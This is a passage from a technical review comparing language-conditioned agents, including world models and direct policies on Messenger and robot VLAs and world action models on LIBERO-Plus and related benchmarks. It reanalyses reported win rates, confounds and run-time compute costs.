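| FourRooms (find the goal) | Not reached | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| Dynamic Obstacles (avoid moving objects) | 533,333 | 3,500,000 (one run) | 1,643 |
| Memory (match an object seen earlier) | Not reached | Not reached | 1,221 |

DreamerV3 solved two tasks that DQN never did, but DQN was faster and more reliable at avoiding moving objects. Unlike a standard DQN, DreamerV3 also has a memory, which helps when the agent sees only part of the grid. The full study covers 16 interactive tasks, most of them without language, and compares a model-free learner with a model-based one on each. The model-based learner reached the target in fewer steps on 11 tasks and the model-free learner on four, while neither reached it on the Memory task. A learned model therefore usually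 saved experience, but the amount varied a great deal.

The coding agent's low step counts in MiniGrid did not depend entirely on the source code. Without it, the agent still reached 100% on all four tasks, using a task description, interface documentation and feedback from its own attempts. The language model evidently already had much of the knowledge it needed. Access to the source code made the agent's programs somewhat more efficient. In FourRooms, for instance, the agent could read that each inner wall has exactly one opening, and its programs averaged 28 actions per episode, compared with 34 without the source code.

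Access to the code made a much larger difference in a simulated kitchen, where the agent had only recordings to work from. In the dataset with few complete successes, its programs finished all four tasks in 92% of episodes when it had the code and 3% when it did not. The recordings included rewards but not which object had earned them, and the code contained the missing rules.

The approach was weak at fine continuous control. On recordings of simulated walking and running robots, the programs averaged 59.9 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while the best learned method averaged 80.6. On tasks for a simulated hand, they scored 17.4, half the score of plain imitation. One program for a two-legged walker improved at predicting the recorded actions that led to high reward, but the walker finished behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. Even when the coding agent could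 test its programs, on another walking task called BipedalWalker, it needed about 530,000 steps to reach the target, only 16% fewer than a model-free learner. A physics simulator's code specifies how forces move a body, but not which forces will keep it walking, and those are difficult to find.

In the grid worlds, an agent with an accurate and readable model needs very little experience. But people had written these simulators beforehand, and the step counts exclude that work, so the study doesn't show that an agent could learn such a model from little experience. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no prewritten simulator, so it has to build its model from recordings and its own attempts, as WMPO and Imagine-RL do, and most of the experience goes into that.

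## Transfer to unseen games and unseen wording

An agent that has learned to read manuals could use them to play a game it has never seen well from the start. Messenger was designed to test this, and researchers have tried both direct policies and world models on its unseen games.

### What can be new

Hanjie and colleagues call the three versions of Messenger S1 (the entities stand still), S2 (they move) and S3 (some look identical and differ only in how they move).

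Training uses 44 assignments of roles to entities, and testing uses 32. An entity that holds the message in a test game never holds it in training, and one that is the goal in a test game is never the goal in training. The test manuals also use descriptions that do not appear in training.

Every S2 training game has one entity that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stands still. The test games can have any mix, such as three chasers. Another set of games, S2-dev, has new roles but keeps the training mix.

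Zhang and colleagues, who built EMMA-LWM, also created MESSENGER-WM, a variant of S2 whose 1,536 training games include various combinations of movements. It tests compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In the NewCombo split, three entities appear together for the first time, but each has a role and movement it had in training. In NewAttr, the three have appeared together before, but each has a new role, a new movement or a new pairing of the two. NewAll combines both changes.

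| What is new | Example | Where it is tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "scholar" instead of "researcher" | All stages and splits |
| Group of entities | A dog, a whale and a queen meet for the first time | All except NewAttr |
| Role | The dog is the goal for the first time | All except NewCombo |
| Pairing of role and movement | The dog has been an enemy and has chased the agent, but never both at once | S2, S2-dev, S3, NewAttr, NewAll |
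| Mix of movements | All three entities chase the agent | S2, NewAttr, NewAll |

### Win rates on unseen Messenger games

Nguyen and Lee compare LED-WM with Dynalang, EMMA and CRL. CRL is a direct policy from *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

Two rows of their comparison need correcting. They give Dynalang's win rates as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 but use percentages for the other agents. Dynalang's figures are probably fractions, meaning 3% or 4%, which is close to random play. For EMMA with a curriculum (training on the easier stages first), they list 88%, 95% and 22%, which are its win rates on training games. Hanjie and colleagues report 85%, 85% and 10% on test games. The table uses the corrected figures and adds some of Hanjie and colleagues' other results.

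| Player | S1 | S2 | S2-dev | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 7.8% | 2.1% | – | 1.6% |
| Dynalang (world model) | 3% | 4% | – | 3% |
| txt2π (direct policy) | 2.5% | 0.3% | – | 2.6% |
| EMMA without curriculum (direct policy) | 85% | 45% | – | 10% |
| EMMA with curriculum (direct policy) | 85% | 85% | – | 10% |
| CRL (direct policy) | 88% | 76% | – | 32% |
| LED-WM (world model) | 100% | 51.6% | 96.6% | 35.0% |
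| EMMA given the correct sentence for each entity | 97% | 87% | – | 80% |
| Human experts | 98% | 98% | – | 84% |

The two EMMA rows differ only on S2. The curriculum starts with S1, so that stage is the same in both rows. The S3 figures with and without a curriculum are identical, including the margin of error, so they are probably the same result.

LED-WM wins every S1 game and is about level with CRL on S3, but it does much worse than CRL on S2. As in training, EMMA does far better on S3 when it is given the correct matches between sentences and entities. LED-WM has an average score of −0.11 and a 35% win rate on S3, which means nearly all its lost games ended at −1, before it had picked up the message.

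### Why LED-WM loses on S2

Nguyen and Lee suggest that LED-WM does poorly on S2 because it saw only one mix of movements in training and learned false links between entities and roles, such as "a dog is always a goal". S2-dev also has new roles, so false links cannot explain why LED-WM scores 45 points higher there. The gap must come mainly from the new mixes of movements in S2.

A likely cause is the record of each entity's movement that LED-WM uses to find the matching sentence. In S2 training, one entity flees, one chases and one stands still, so the network can match entities to sentences by movement alone, without learning their names. In a test game with three chasers, only the names distinguish the sentences. Training LED-WM on S2 without the movement record would test this explanation.

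EMMA's results are consistent with agents relying on movement instead of learning names. Nothing moves in S1, so an agent that starts there has to learn names. EMMA won about 95% of its S2 training games whether or not it started in S1, but it won 85% of the test games with the S1 start and 45% without it. EMMA does not use movement to look up sentences, but its policy network receives the last three frames and could learn a similar shortcut from them.

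The 45% figure comes from Peng and colleagues, whose version of EMMA learned S2 from scratch in 30 million steps. Hanjie and colleagues had found that EMMA could not learn S2 from scratch. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

Zhong and colleagues applied LDD to EMMA's network, using predictive pretraining instead of S1, and the average reward on S2 stayed below 0. An 85% win rate would give an average reward above 1, so the easier S1 stage may have helped more than predictive pretraining, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

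### How CRL breaks false links

Like EMMA, CRL replaces each entity on the grid with vectors computed from its symbol and the manual. Peng and colleagues call these vectors concepts. Like txt2π, CRL processes the text in several rounds, each building on the last. CRL adds a penalty when a concept reveals which entity it came from.

The penalty is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the entity e tells you about its concept c:

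I(e; c) = E [ log ( p(e, c) / (p(e) p(c)) ) ]

If the two are independent, I is 0. Suppose every training game contains a dog, a bird and a fish. The dog is never the goal, the bird never holds the message, the fish is never the enemy, and each animal takes its other two roles equally often. A concept that contains only the role carries 0.58 bits of information about the animal. A concept that also reveals which animal it is carries 1.58 bits, and a policy could use the extra bit to learn behaviour specific to dogs. The penalty is smaller for the concept that contains only the role.

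Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so Peng and colleagues minimise an estimate of it:

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log q(cᵢ | eᵢ) − log q(cⱼ | eᵢ) ]

Here q is a small network that predicts a concept from the entity alone. The estimate is large if q assigns a much higher probability to an entity's own concept than to concepts drawn from all the entities. A second penalty limits how much information passes from the text to the concepts, which discourages irrelevant detail. CRL adds both penalties to the usual reinforcement-learning loss.

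In the example, even a perfect role concept carries 0.58 bits of information about the animal, so removing all of that information would make some roles wrong. The penalty's weight therefore has to balance independence from the entity against accuracy.

On S2, CRL won 98% of its training games and 76% of the test games. On S3, it won 43% of the training games and 32% of the test games. Without the two penalties, its network did about as well as earlier methods, so most of the improvement came from the penalties.

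CRL also did well on RTFM, winning 86% of games after learning the simplest version and then training for another 30 million steps on the full game. txt2π won 40% after 50 million steps of the same kind of transfer. CRL still needed to learn the simplest version first, since it won only 16% when trained on the full game from scratch.

Nothing about this penalty requires a direct policy. Nguyen and Lee suggest adding a similar mechanism to LED-WM.

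### Why Dynalang learns its training games but fails on new ones

Lin and colleagues reported only training performance on Messenger, where Dynalang learned even S3 better than EMMA did. Nguyen and Lee attribute Dynalang's failure on new games to its lack of a link between sentences and entities.

With 44 role assignments, a network needs only about 5.5 bits to identify the current one. It could learn to recognise each training game from the entities and a few words in the manual, and then recall the roles. This would work in training but fail in any new game.

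txt2π has the same problem although it has no world model. It also reads the manual as one long string, without linking each sentence to an entity. It won 98% of its S1 training games and 94% of its S2 training games, but 2.5% and 0.3% of the test games. On S2 this is worse than random play, probably because the test games never give the message or the goal to an entity that had that role in training. Memorised roles are therefore misleading.

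### New words and missing sentences

When Hanjie and colleagues reworded the S2 test manuals with synonyms that EMMA had never seen in training, its win rate fell from 85% to 75%. A method that matched words to symbols by counting how often they occurred together won only 8.5% of games. EMMA's advantage probably comes in part from BERT's knowledge of synonyms.

EMMA still won 78% of games when given a sentence about an entity absent from the game, so the extra sentence did little harm. But when Hanjie and colleagues deleted one of the three sentences, EMMA won only 33%. The missing role could be worked out by elimination, but EMMA often failed to do this.

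Other versions, trained on manuals that sometimes contained negations such as "the mage is not the message", averaged 59% on S2 test games, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. An agent that can match each sentence to an entity may still be unable to combine information from several sentences.

### Predicting unseen games

MESSENGER-WM lets researchers test a world model without a policy. Zhang and colleagues compared EMMA-LWM with an ordinary Transformer, a model that receives no text, and an oracle that receives a simplified description of each entity, such as "mage fleeing goal", already matched to that entity.

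They measured each model's prediction loss on real games, given what had happened so far. They also had each model simulate whole games from the first frame and the real player's actions. For these simulations, the table shows the average error in each entity's distance from the player and the share of predicted non-zero rewards that were correct. Each cell gives the result for NewCombo, then NewAll.

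| Model | Prediction loss | Distance error | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.12 / 0.19 | 2.04 / 3.00 | 39% / 15% |
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 1.68 | 68% / 50% |
| EMMA-LWM | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 1.29 | 88% / 70% |
| Oracle | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.49 / 0.92 | 93% / 77% |

The differences in prediction loss look small because most predictions are easy, such as predicting that an entity will keep its symbol. In simulated games, where errors can build up and rewards depend on knowing the roles, the differences are much larger. Even EMMA-LWM gets three in ten of its predicted rewards wrong on NewAll.

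The ordinary Transformer generalises much better here than Dynalang did on Messenger. It was trained on 1,536 games instead of 44, and the larger set is harder to memorise, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

Zhang and colleagues also used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to identify the entity in each sentence. It identified all three entities correctly in about 90% of games, but only 25% of the rewards that the resulting world model predicted on NewAll were correct. ChatGPT's mistakes alone seem unlikely to explain so many wrong predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that EMMA-LWM also benefits from learning to find names and other attributes together.

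### Acting in unseen games

The next table shows average scores in the real test games, where a perfect game scores 1.5. The policies in the first four rows learned inside each model by imitating an expert, while LED-WM's policy learned from reward.

| World model | NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| EMMA-LWM | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
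| Oracle | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| LED-WM | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

Text makes little difference on NewCombo, where each entity keeps a familiar role and movement, but it makes a large difference on the other splits. On NewAll, the model without text has a negative average score, so EMMA-LWM's lead of 0.83 points is a better measure than the ratio of "three to four times" given by Zhang and colleagues.

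LED-WM does better than EMMA-LWM without an expert, but this doesn't prove that its world model is more accurate. It also beats the oracle, which suggests that the imitation procedure limited the other policies. The expert they imitated went to the message and then the goal without trying to avoid the enemy. LED-WM also trained on 10 million steps of its own play, compared with at most 3.2 million recorded steps for EMMA-LWM.

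LED-WM scores well on NewAttr and NewAll, even though both contain new mixes of movements, which hurt its performance so much on S2. The most likely reason is that MESSENGER-WM's training games already contain several mixes.

When Nguyen and Lee trained the policy further on imagined versions of the test games, its average score on S2-dev rose only from 1.448 to 1.451. Their statistical test gives a gain between 0.014 and 0.019, which is also small but does not match these averages. On S3, the score rose from −0.11 to −0.01, about the same as turning four losses in every hundred games into wins, but scores after this training varied between runs by about as much (standard deviation 0.12).

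### What matters besides the choice of approach

These results suggest that a mechanism for matching each sentence to its entity matters at least as much as the choice between a direct policy and a world model. On S2, EMMA wins 85% of test games and LED-WM wins 51.6%, both with such a mechanism. Without one, txt2π wins 0.3% and Dynalang wins 4%. These agents differ in other ways too, but EMMA-LWM and the ordinary Transformer differ mainly in how the text enters the model, and EMMA-LWM predicts rewards considerably better.

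Having training games that break false correlations matters about as much. LED-WM's win rate nearly doubles when the test games have the same mix of movements as the training games. CRL shows that adding a penalty to the loss can make up for some of the bias in the training games.

Among agents with a matching mechanism, neither approach is consistently ahead. LED-WM is better on S1, EMMA and CRL are better on S2, and CRL and LED-WM are about equal on S3. LED-WM, the world model, learned from fewer steps (1 million on S1 and 20 million on S3, compared with 30 million on each stage for CRL). A fair test would give a direct policy and a world model the same encoder, the same training games and the same penalties.

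### Beyond symbolic grids

In all these games, the agent receives the position and symbol of each entity directly. A robot's camera provides only pixels, so the robot would have to find the objects before it could match sentences to them. Many recent world models learn to divide images into objects, but *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that their performance on unseen combinations of objects "remains relatively understudied".

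Large language models can also play from a manual. In *SmartPlay* (2023), GPT-4, which is far less capable than current models, played Messenger through a text interface and scored 0.80 on S1 and 0.85 on S2, where experienced human players scored 1. The interface may name the entities, as the one for Minecraft does. If so, GPT-4 did not have to learn which symbol was the plane, which is a large part of the problem for the other agents.

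No results on the Messenger test games seem to have appeared since LED-WM in 2025. *Tiresias* (November 2026) introduces LCWM-Bench, a benchmark that tests language-conditioned world models across several domains. The paper says that earlier work had not tested whether a world model could turn free-form instructions into reliable simulations across domains. The benchmark's recordings come with instructions, so it extends the evidence to more varied environments, but not obviously to descriptions of how those environments work.

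## Transfer in large pretrained robot policies

Robot policies built on pretrained networks start with far more knowledge of language than the agents that play Messenger. It is less clear whether these policies can act on that knowledge when the scene, task or wording is missing from their robot data. In 2026, several groups compared vision-language-action models (VLAs) with world action models (WAMs), which also learn to predict the future, and reached conflicting conclusions.

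### New tasks

The most favourable result for prediction comes from DreamZero, NVIDIA's WAM. Ye and colleagues compared it with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. They trained two versions of each VLA, one starting from a vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data and one from released weights already trained on thousands of hours of data from many robots. They then trained every model on the same 500 hours of data from the two-armed robot, with the same batch size and number of updates.

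The tests used unfamiliar surroundings and objects. Ten tasks, such as folding shirts, appeared in the training data, and ten, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, did not. Each policy made 80 attempts at each set of tasks, scored with partial credit. A separate comparison used a single-armed robot and the public DROID data.

| Robot and tasks | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA | VLAs without robot pretraining |
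|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near 0 |
| Two arms, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Below 1% |
| One arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% | – |

DreamZero's lead is more than twofold on the two-armed robot but only about 1.5-fold on the single-armed one, where it fully completed 9 of 40 attempts at new tasks, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. On the two-armed robot, the lead is nearly the same for familiar tasks as for new ones. Most of that lead therefore seems to come from learning more from varied data, or from coping better with new places and objects, rather than from a special ability to follow instructions for new tasks.

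On the new tasks, the pretrained VLAs often reached for and grasped objects regardless of the instruction. This earned them partial credit, so their scores may overstate their language understanding.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether DreamZero outperformed the VLAs because it was larger. On easy pick-and-place tasks, versions of DreamZero with 5 and 14 billion parameters scored 21% and 50%, while VLAs of the same sizes scored 0%. The VLAs hovered near objects without touching them. They evidently had not learned to grasp from this data, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they understood language.

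Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested policies on new tasks in simulation. They trained the policies on three of the four ten-task suites in LIBERO, the household benchmark, tested them on the fourth, and repeated this for each suite. Among policies with robot pretraining, π0.5 succeeded 9.4% of the time and LingBot-VA, a WAM, 15.2%. Without robot pretraining, a small VLA called VLA-Adapter succeeded 0.3% of the time and three WAMs between 2.1% and 10.1%. The WAMs did slightly better, but no policy could reliably follow instructions for tasks outside its training.

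Videos of the missing tasks made a much larger difference, even without any record of the robot's actions. With them, Simple-WAM, the model that Zhou and colleagues propose, rose from 10.1% to 73.6%. DreamZero also improved on nine of its new tasks, from 38.3% to 54.3% after 12 minutes of human video, although standard errors of 8 to 10 points make the size of that gain uncertain. An ordinary VLA can't train on such video because the video has no recorded actions to imitate. Kadam and Parsa describe some VLAs that can, by first inferring a compressed "latent action" from each change between frames.

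This is an advantage for prediction, but it is not quite transfer of language. The videos presumably came with their instructions, so before the test the WAM had already been trained on examples of those instructions being carried out.

### Familiar tasks in changed scenes

LIBERO-Plus contains about 10,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks. Each changes one of seven things: the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the arrangement of objects. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare released models and introduces a similar benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, for two-armed robots. In this Huawei study, some of the main models had the following success rates.

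| Benchmark | Policy | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | LingBot-VA (WAM) | 92.1% | 74.2% |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4% | 58.6% |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | X-VLA (VLA) | 65.6% | 53.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Cosmos-Policy (WAM) | 98.5% | 82.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus | GE-Act (WAM) | 94.4% | 80.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus | X-VLA (VLA) | 98.1% | 71.4% |

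A WAM came first on one benchmark and a VLA on the other. LingBot-VA's win was also due in large part to its higher original success rate, since it and X-VLA both kept about 81% of theirs. Cosmos-Policy is better evidence for prediction. It had no general robot training before it learned the benchmark's tasks, yet it came close to π0.5, which had learned from many robots, homes and web images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining reduces the variety of robot data a policy needs.

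Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, instead found that WAMs fit familiar conditions better and that VLAs generalise better to unfamiliar ones. They describe their cleanest comparison as the one between the VLA StarVLA and Fast-WAM, both without robot pretraining. Fast-WAM scored slightly higher on ordinary LIBERO (97.6% against 96.6%) but much lower on LIBERO-Plus (51.5% against 74.1%).

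They suggest that errors build up when a WAM predicts several frames ahead in an unfamiliar scene. This can't explain Fast-WAM's result, because Fast-WAM generates no frames when it acts. Results also depend on which WAM is tested. ImageWAM, which predicts a single future frame and also had no robot pretraining, scored 83.1% on LIBERO-Plus in the same table, nine points above StarVLA.

The results for Wang and colleagues' own model, OpenWAM-α, are more puzzling. It was trained on about 6,400 hours of human and robot recordings and scored 99.3% on LIBERO, but only 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus. It did worst with new camera angles (33.8%) and image noise (39.8%), but its score also fell by more than 20 points when the robot's starting pose (76.1%) or the arrangement of objects (77.5%) changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to a lack of varied single-arm data and to training the model to predict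 compressed pixels, which change a great deal when the camera moves. They deserve some credit for reporting results that count against the kind of model they built.

### Adding prediction to a VLA

A cleaner way to find out what prediction contributes is to add it to a policy and leave the rest alone. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, did this with a VLA built on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. A frozen encoder turned future frames into features z, and the policy learned to produce a matching prediction ẑ by minimising

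L = L_action + λ (1 − cos(ẑ, z))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a perfect prediction adds nothing to the loss. Ma and colleagues tried four ways of connecting the prediction to the actions:

- Alignment: the VLA's own visual features have to predict the future, and the predictor is discarded after training.
- Queries: extra tokens gather information about the future, and the action head reads them.
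- Parallel network: a separate network predicts the future, and the action head reads its internal features at every layer.
- External predictor: a standalone network finishes its prediction first, and the action head reads the result.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | New camera angle | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 96.7% | 71.8% | 48.2% | 91.4% |
| Alignment | 98.6% | 74.1% | 58.0% | 89.5% |
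| Queries | 97.6% | 72.9% | 54.4% | 88.5% |
| Parallel network | 97.9% | 76.2% | 59.7% | 91.6% |
| External predictor | 98.2% | 74.7% | 55.7% | 91.2% |

Every form of prediction improved overall performance on LIBERO-Plus, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. The gains were largest for new camera angles. For reworded instructions, prediction made no difference or slightly reduced performance. One likely reason, suggested earlier for WAMs, is that words don't improve a prediction when the scene already makes the task clear.

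The choice of what to predict also affects performance. Predicting features from DINOv3 and SigLIP, encoders that capture what an image contains, helped with all four connections. Features from V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder, gave the parallel network its largest gain in changed scenes but made the external predictor worse than no prediction. Predicting compressed pixels, as many WAMs do, tended to hurt performance in changed scenes, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation of OpenWAM-α's failures.

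### Prediction and the choice of object

A robot can complete a task and still knock over other objects. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, therefore measured how far objects other than the target had moved by the end of each attempt, for seven released policies on LIBERO.

| Policy | When it predicts the future | Success | Average movement of wrong objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Together with actions | 98.0% | 0.011 |
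| LingBot-VA | Before choosing actions | 98.0% | 0.157 |
| VLA-JEPA | In training only | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| Fast-WAM | In training only | 95.3% | 0.212 |
| π0.5 | Never | 96.6% | 0.211 |
| X-VLA | Never | 95.8% | 0.220 |
| π0 | Never | 66.9% | 0.225 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that WAMs are generally better at singling out the target, and that predicting the future while acting contributes to this. The table only partly supports these conclusions. Fast-WAM disturbed other objects as much as the VLAs did, and VLA-JEPA, which doesn't predict the future while acting, disturbed them less than LingBot-VA did. LingBot-VA was tested only on the suite of long tasks, however, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. VLA-JEPA also starts from a vision-language model, and Zhang and colleagues classify it as a hybrid rather than a WAM, so a difference between the two families can depend on how one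 classifies it.

They also analysed the networks with sparse autoencoders, which express each of a network's internal states as a combination of a few features. They labelled a sample of these features by hand as memorised, reactive or predictive, and trained a classifier to label the rest. They counted a feature as predictive if it resembled the network's later states or helped to forecast its later actions. Predictive features were clearest in WAMs that predict the future before acting. However, a network can represent something without using it, as Jiang and colleagues' robots showed.

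### Reworded instructions

The scores below, from the main table in Zhou and colleagues' paper, are for LIBERO-Plus tasks in which only the instruction changes.

| Policy | Kind | Robot pretraining | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | Yes | 80.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | VLA | No | 73.8% |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | Yes | 82.3% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM, predicts in training only | No | 73.3% |
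| Fast-WAM-Joint | WAM, generates the future while acting | No | 94.8% |
| Simple-WAM | WAM, reads unfinished predictions while acting | No | 96.2% |

Two of the WAMs score far above the VLAs, but the other two score about the same as them. Other VLAs also handle new wording better than those in this table. StarVLA scored 88.5% in Wang and colleagues' table, and Ma and colleagues' VLA without prediction scored 91.4%. Neither had robot pretraining. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 87.3% to 74.4% on reworded instructions, but it already led by almost the same margin on the original ones. Rewording lowered each model's score by only four to five points.

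The comparison between Fast-WAM and Fast-WAM-Joint is more informative because the two share a backbone, training data and training budget, and differ only in whether the action network has access to the future frames. This access raised the score for reworded instructions by 21.5 points, but prediction gave no such benefit in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

The studies may have reached different results because their predictors were trained on different data, though neither study tested this. Fast-WAM-Joint predicts with a video generator trained on a huge number of captioned videos, so it may predict much the same future for "click the bell" and "press down on the service bell". Ma and colleagues' parallel network was trained from scratch on robot demonstrations alone. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from captioned video and reaches the actions through the predicted future.

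### Do these scores show grounding?

A policy may be robust to rewording only because it ignores its instructions. This is a practical concern, since LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) reported that policies could ignore the instruction and still succeed.

By a rough calculation, a policy that ignored its instructions could still average 77.5% success across LIBERO's four suites. The goal suite sets ten different tasks in a single scene, so a policy needs the instructions to tell them apart. If the image alone always identified the task in the other three suites, a policy that ignored the words but moved perfectly would succeed on every task in those three and on one in ten in the goal suite.

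Fast-WAM's 73.3% and VLA-Adapter's 73.8% are therefore no better than expected if these policies could not use the reworded instruction at all. π0.5 and LingBot-VA score only a little higher. The policies that score about 95% must be using the reworded instruction, but they only have to match it to one of ten goals they were trained on, which is much easier than interpreting a new request.

A better test keeps the scene and changes what the instruction asks for. Jiang and colleagues ran such a test, and both VLAs and WAMs mostly failed it. Zhou and colleagues tested WAMs but no VLA. They included two real-robot tasks in which the instruction gives the order for handling the objects, and recorded whether the robot followed it. Averaged over these and two other tasks, three kinds of WAM performed within 2.3 points of each other under familiar conditions.

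VLABench, another simulated benchmark, also makes the words matter more. In its commonsense split, the robot needs general knowledge to work out which object the instruction means, and its instruction split contains indirect requests. Wang and colleagues report these success rates for two WAMs and two VLAs:

| Split | OpenWAM-α (WAM) | Bridge-WA (WAM) | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (VLA) | π0.5 (VLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
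| Familiar conditions | 83.4% | 78.0% | 75.6% | 65.4% |
| New categories of object | 38.1% | 23.0% | 53.0% | 38.2% |
| Common sense | 58.0% | 51.1% | 48.4% | 43.9% |
| Indirect instructions | 53.8% | 67.0% | 55.8% | 48.2% |
| New textures | 61.4% | 45.0% | 62.6% | 44.9% |

A WAM has the highest score on both splits that test language, and a VLA has the highest score on new objects. If VLAs got their knowledge of words from vision-language models and WAMs got their knowledge of scenes from video generators, one would expect nearly the opposite. The result also weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that VLAs generalise better. When comparing the two families, they count VLABench's familiar conditions as a success for WAMs but leave out the other four splits.

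Even the best scores on these benchmarks may overstate the policies' abilities. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLAs on tasks designed to isolate six abilities, such as spatial reasoning and combining known skills. The average score was 22.3%. A model trained with SimpleVLA-RL, the simulator-based method described earlier, had reached 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8.0% on these tasks. Nine of the 12 models scored zero on unfamiliar tasks that required a new combination of abilities. The study didn't include WAMs, so it doesn't show whether prediction would help.

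### What the comparisons hold fixed

The results conflict partly because most of the studies compare complete systems. A WAM and a VLA can differ in their pretrained backbone, size, robot pretraining, action head and training budget, as well as in whether they predict the future.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Left to vary | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, VLAs without robot pretraining | Robot data, batch size, updates | Backbone, action head, prediction | DreamZero's developers |
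| Zhang and colleagues | Test tasks | Nearly everything else | A group without a model in the comparison |
| Mai and colleagues | Test tasks, for the most part | Nearly everything else | A group without a model in the comparison |
| Wang and colleagues, StarVLA and Fast-WAM | Absence of robot pretraining | Backbone, action head, prediction | OpenWAM's developers |
| Ma and colleagues | Backbone, robot data, training procedure | Prediction and the parts added for it | A group comparing designs |
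| Zhou and colleagues, Fast-WAM and Fast-WAM-Joint | Backbone, robot data, training budget | Whether actions can read the future | Simple-WAM's developers |

Robot data is probably the most serious confound. Wang and colleagues pretrained copies of one WAM on different 600-hour mixtures and found that pretraining helped modestly in familiar scenes and much more in changed ones. Robot recordings alone worked best in familiar scenes, but adding first-person human video improved results in changed scenes. Kadam and Parsa report that data from other robots and places was also important for π0.5 in unfamiliar homes. When Xiao and colleagues trained π0.5 further on data chosen to target its weaknesses, its score on new test scenarios rose by 72.4 points, far more than any difference between VLAs and WAMs on LIBERO-Plus.

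Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence about adding prediction to a vision-language model. For a video generator, the best evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues' earlier tests of Fast-WAM with and without video training. An experiment covering both is still missing. It would train two policies starting from a vision-language model and two from a video generator, all on the same robot data, with one of each pair also learning to predict the future. All four would need similar sizes, the same action head and the same amount of computation. Language processing would still be hard to equalise, because a VLA processes the instruction inside its vision-language model, while WAMs such as OpenWAM-α use a separate text encoder. An additional condition that gives every policy features from the same text encoder would show how much this difference matters.

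The test should use pairs of instructions for the same scene, such as "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the bowl on the shelf", with some pairs missing from the robot data. A policy that ignores the words can succeed on at most one instruction in each pair. Each instruction should come in several wordings, and the scoring should distinguish reaching for the wrong object from dropping the right one. If the two predictive policies chose the right object more often, that would be evidence that prediction helps with language. If both policies built on the video generator did better, whether or not they learned to predict, the improvement would be due to the captioned videos.

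## What each approach costs at run time

A policy that generalises well can still fail if it takes so long to compute an action that the scene changes first. Ye and colleagues write that a reactive robot must respond to changes within tens of milliseconds. Some agents make one pass through a network per decision, while others make thousands.

### Acting directly and searching

A direct policy such as EMMA runs its network once per action. An agent trained in imagination needs little more computation. Dynalang, for example, encodes the new observation, updates its memory and runs the actor once. A VLA with a flow-matching head makes one pass through its large vision-language model and several through the smaller head to produce a whole chunk of actions.

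Tree search runs the world model many times for each move. The cost is roughly

simulations × steps per simulation × cost of one model step

The Civilization II agent described earlier ran 500 simulations of 20 turns each, or 10,000 simulated turns for every real one. Suppose an agent with a learned model runs 400 simulations per move, as Reader does, and each simulation has ten steps. If the model takes 1 millisecond (ms) per step, one move takes 4 seconds and a game of 32 moves takes over two minutes. With a video model that needs 150 ms per step, one move would take ten minutes. An agent can save time by reusing states already in the tree. It can also run simulations in parallel, but simulations running at the same time can't use each other's results.

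### The cost of an action chunk

WAMs fall between these extremes. For a WAM with separate video and action networks, Zhou and colleagues give the cost of one action chunk as

explicit WAM: K (C_vid + C_act)

latent WAM: C_cur + K C_act

K is the number of refinement steps that turn noise into a chunk of actions, and C_act is the compute needed for one pass through the action network. C_vid is the compute for one pass through the video network when its input includes slots for future frames, and C_cur is the compute when its input is only the current frame. C_vid is much larger than C_act because the video network is bigger and processes far more tokens. The compute for a flow-matching VLA has the same formula as for a latent WAM, with the vision-language model in place of the video network.

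The formulas don't fit DreamZero, whose actions pass through the same network as its video. Ye and colleagues found that generating only the actions would hardly make it faster.

### What latent models lose

In a controlled study from September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a robot can skip predicting the future without losing anything else. They compared an explicit WAM, Fast-WAM-Joint, with a latent one, Fast-WAM. These are the matched pair from the previous section, and they differ only in whether the action network can read the future slots.

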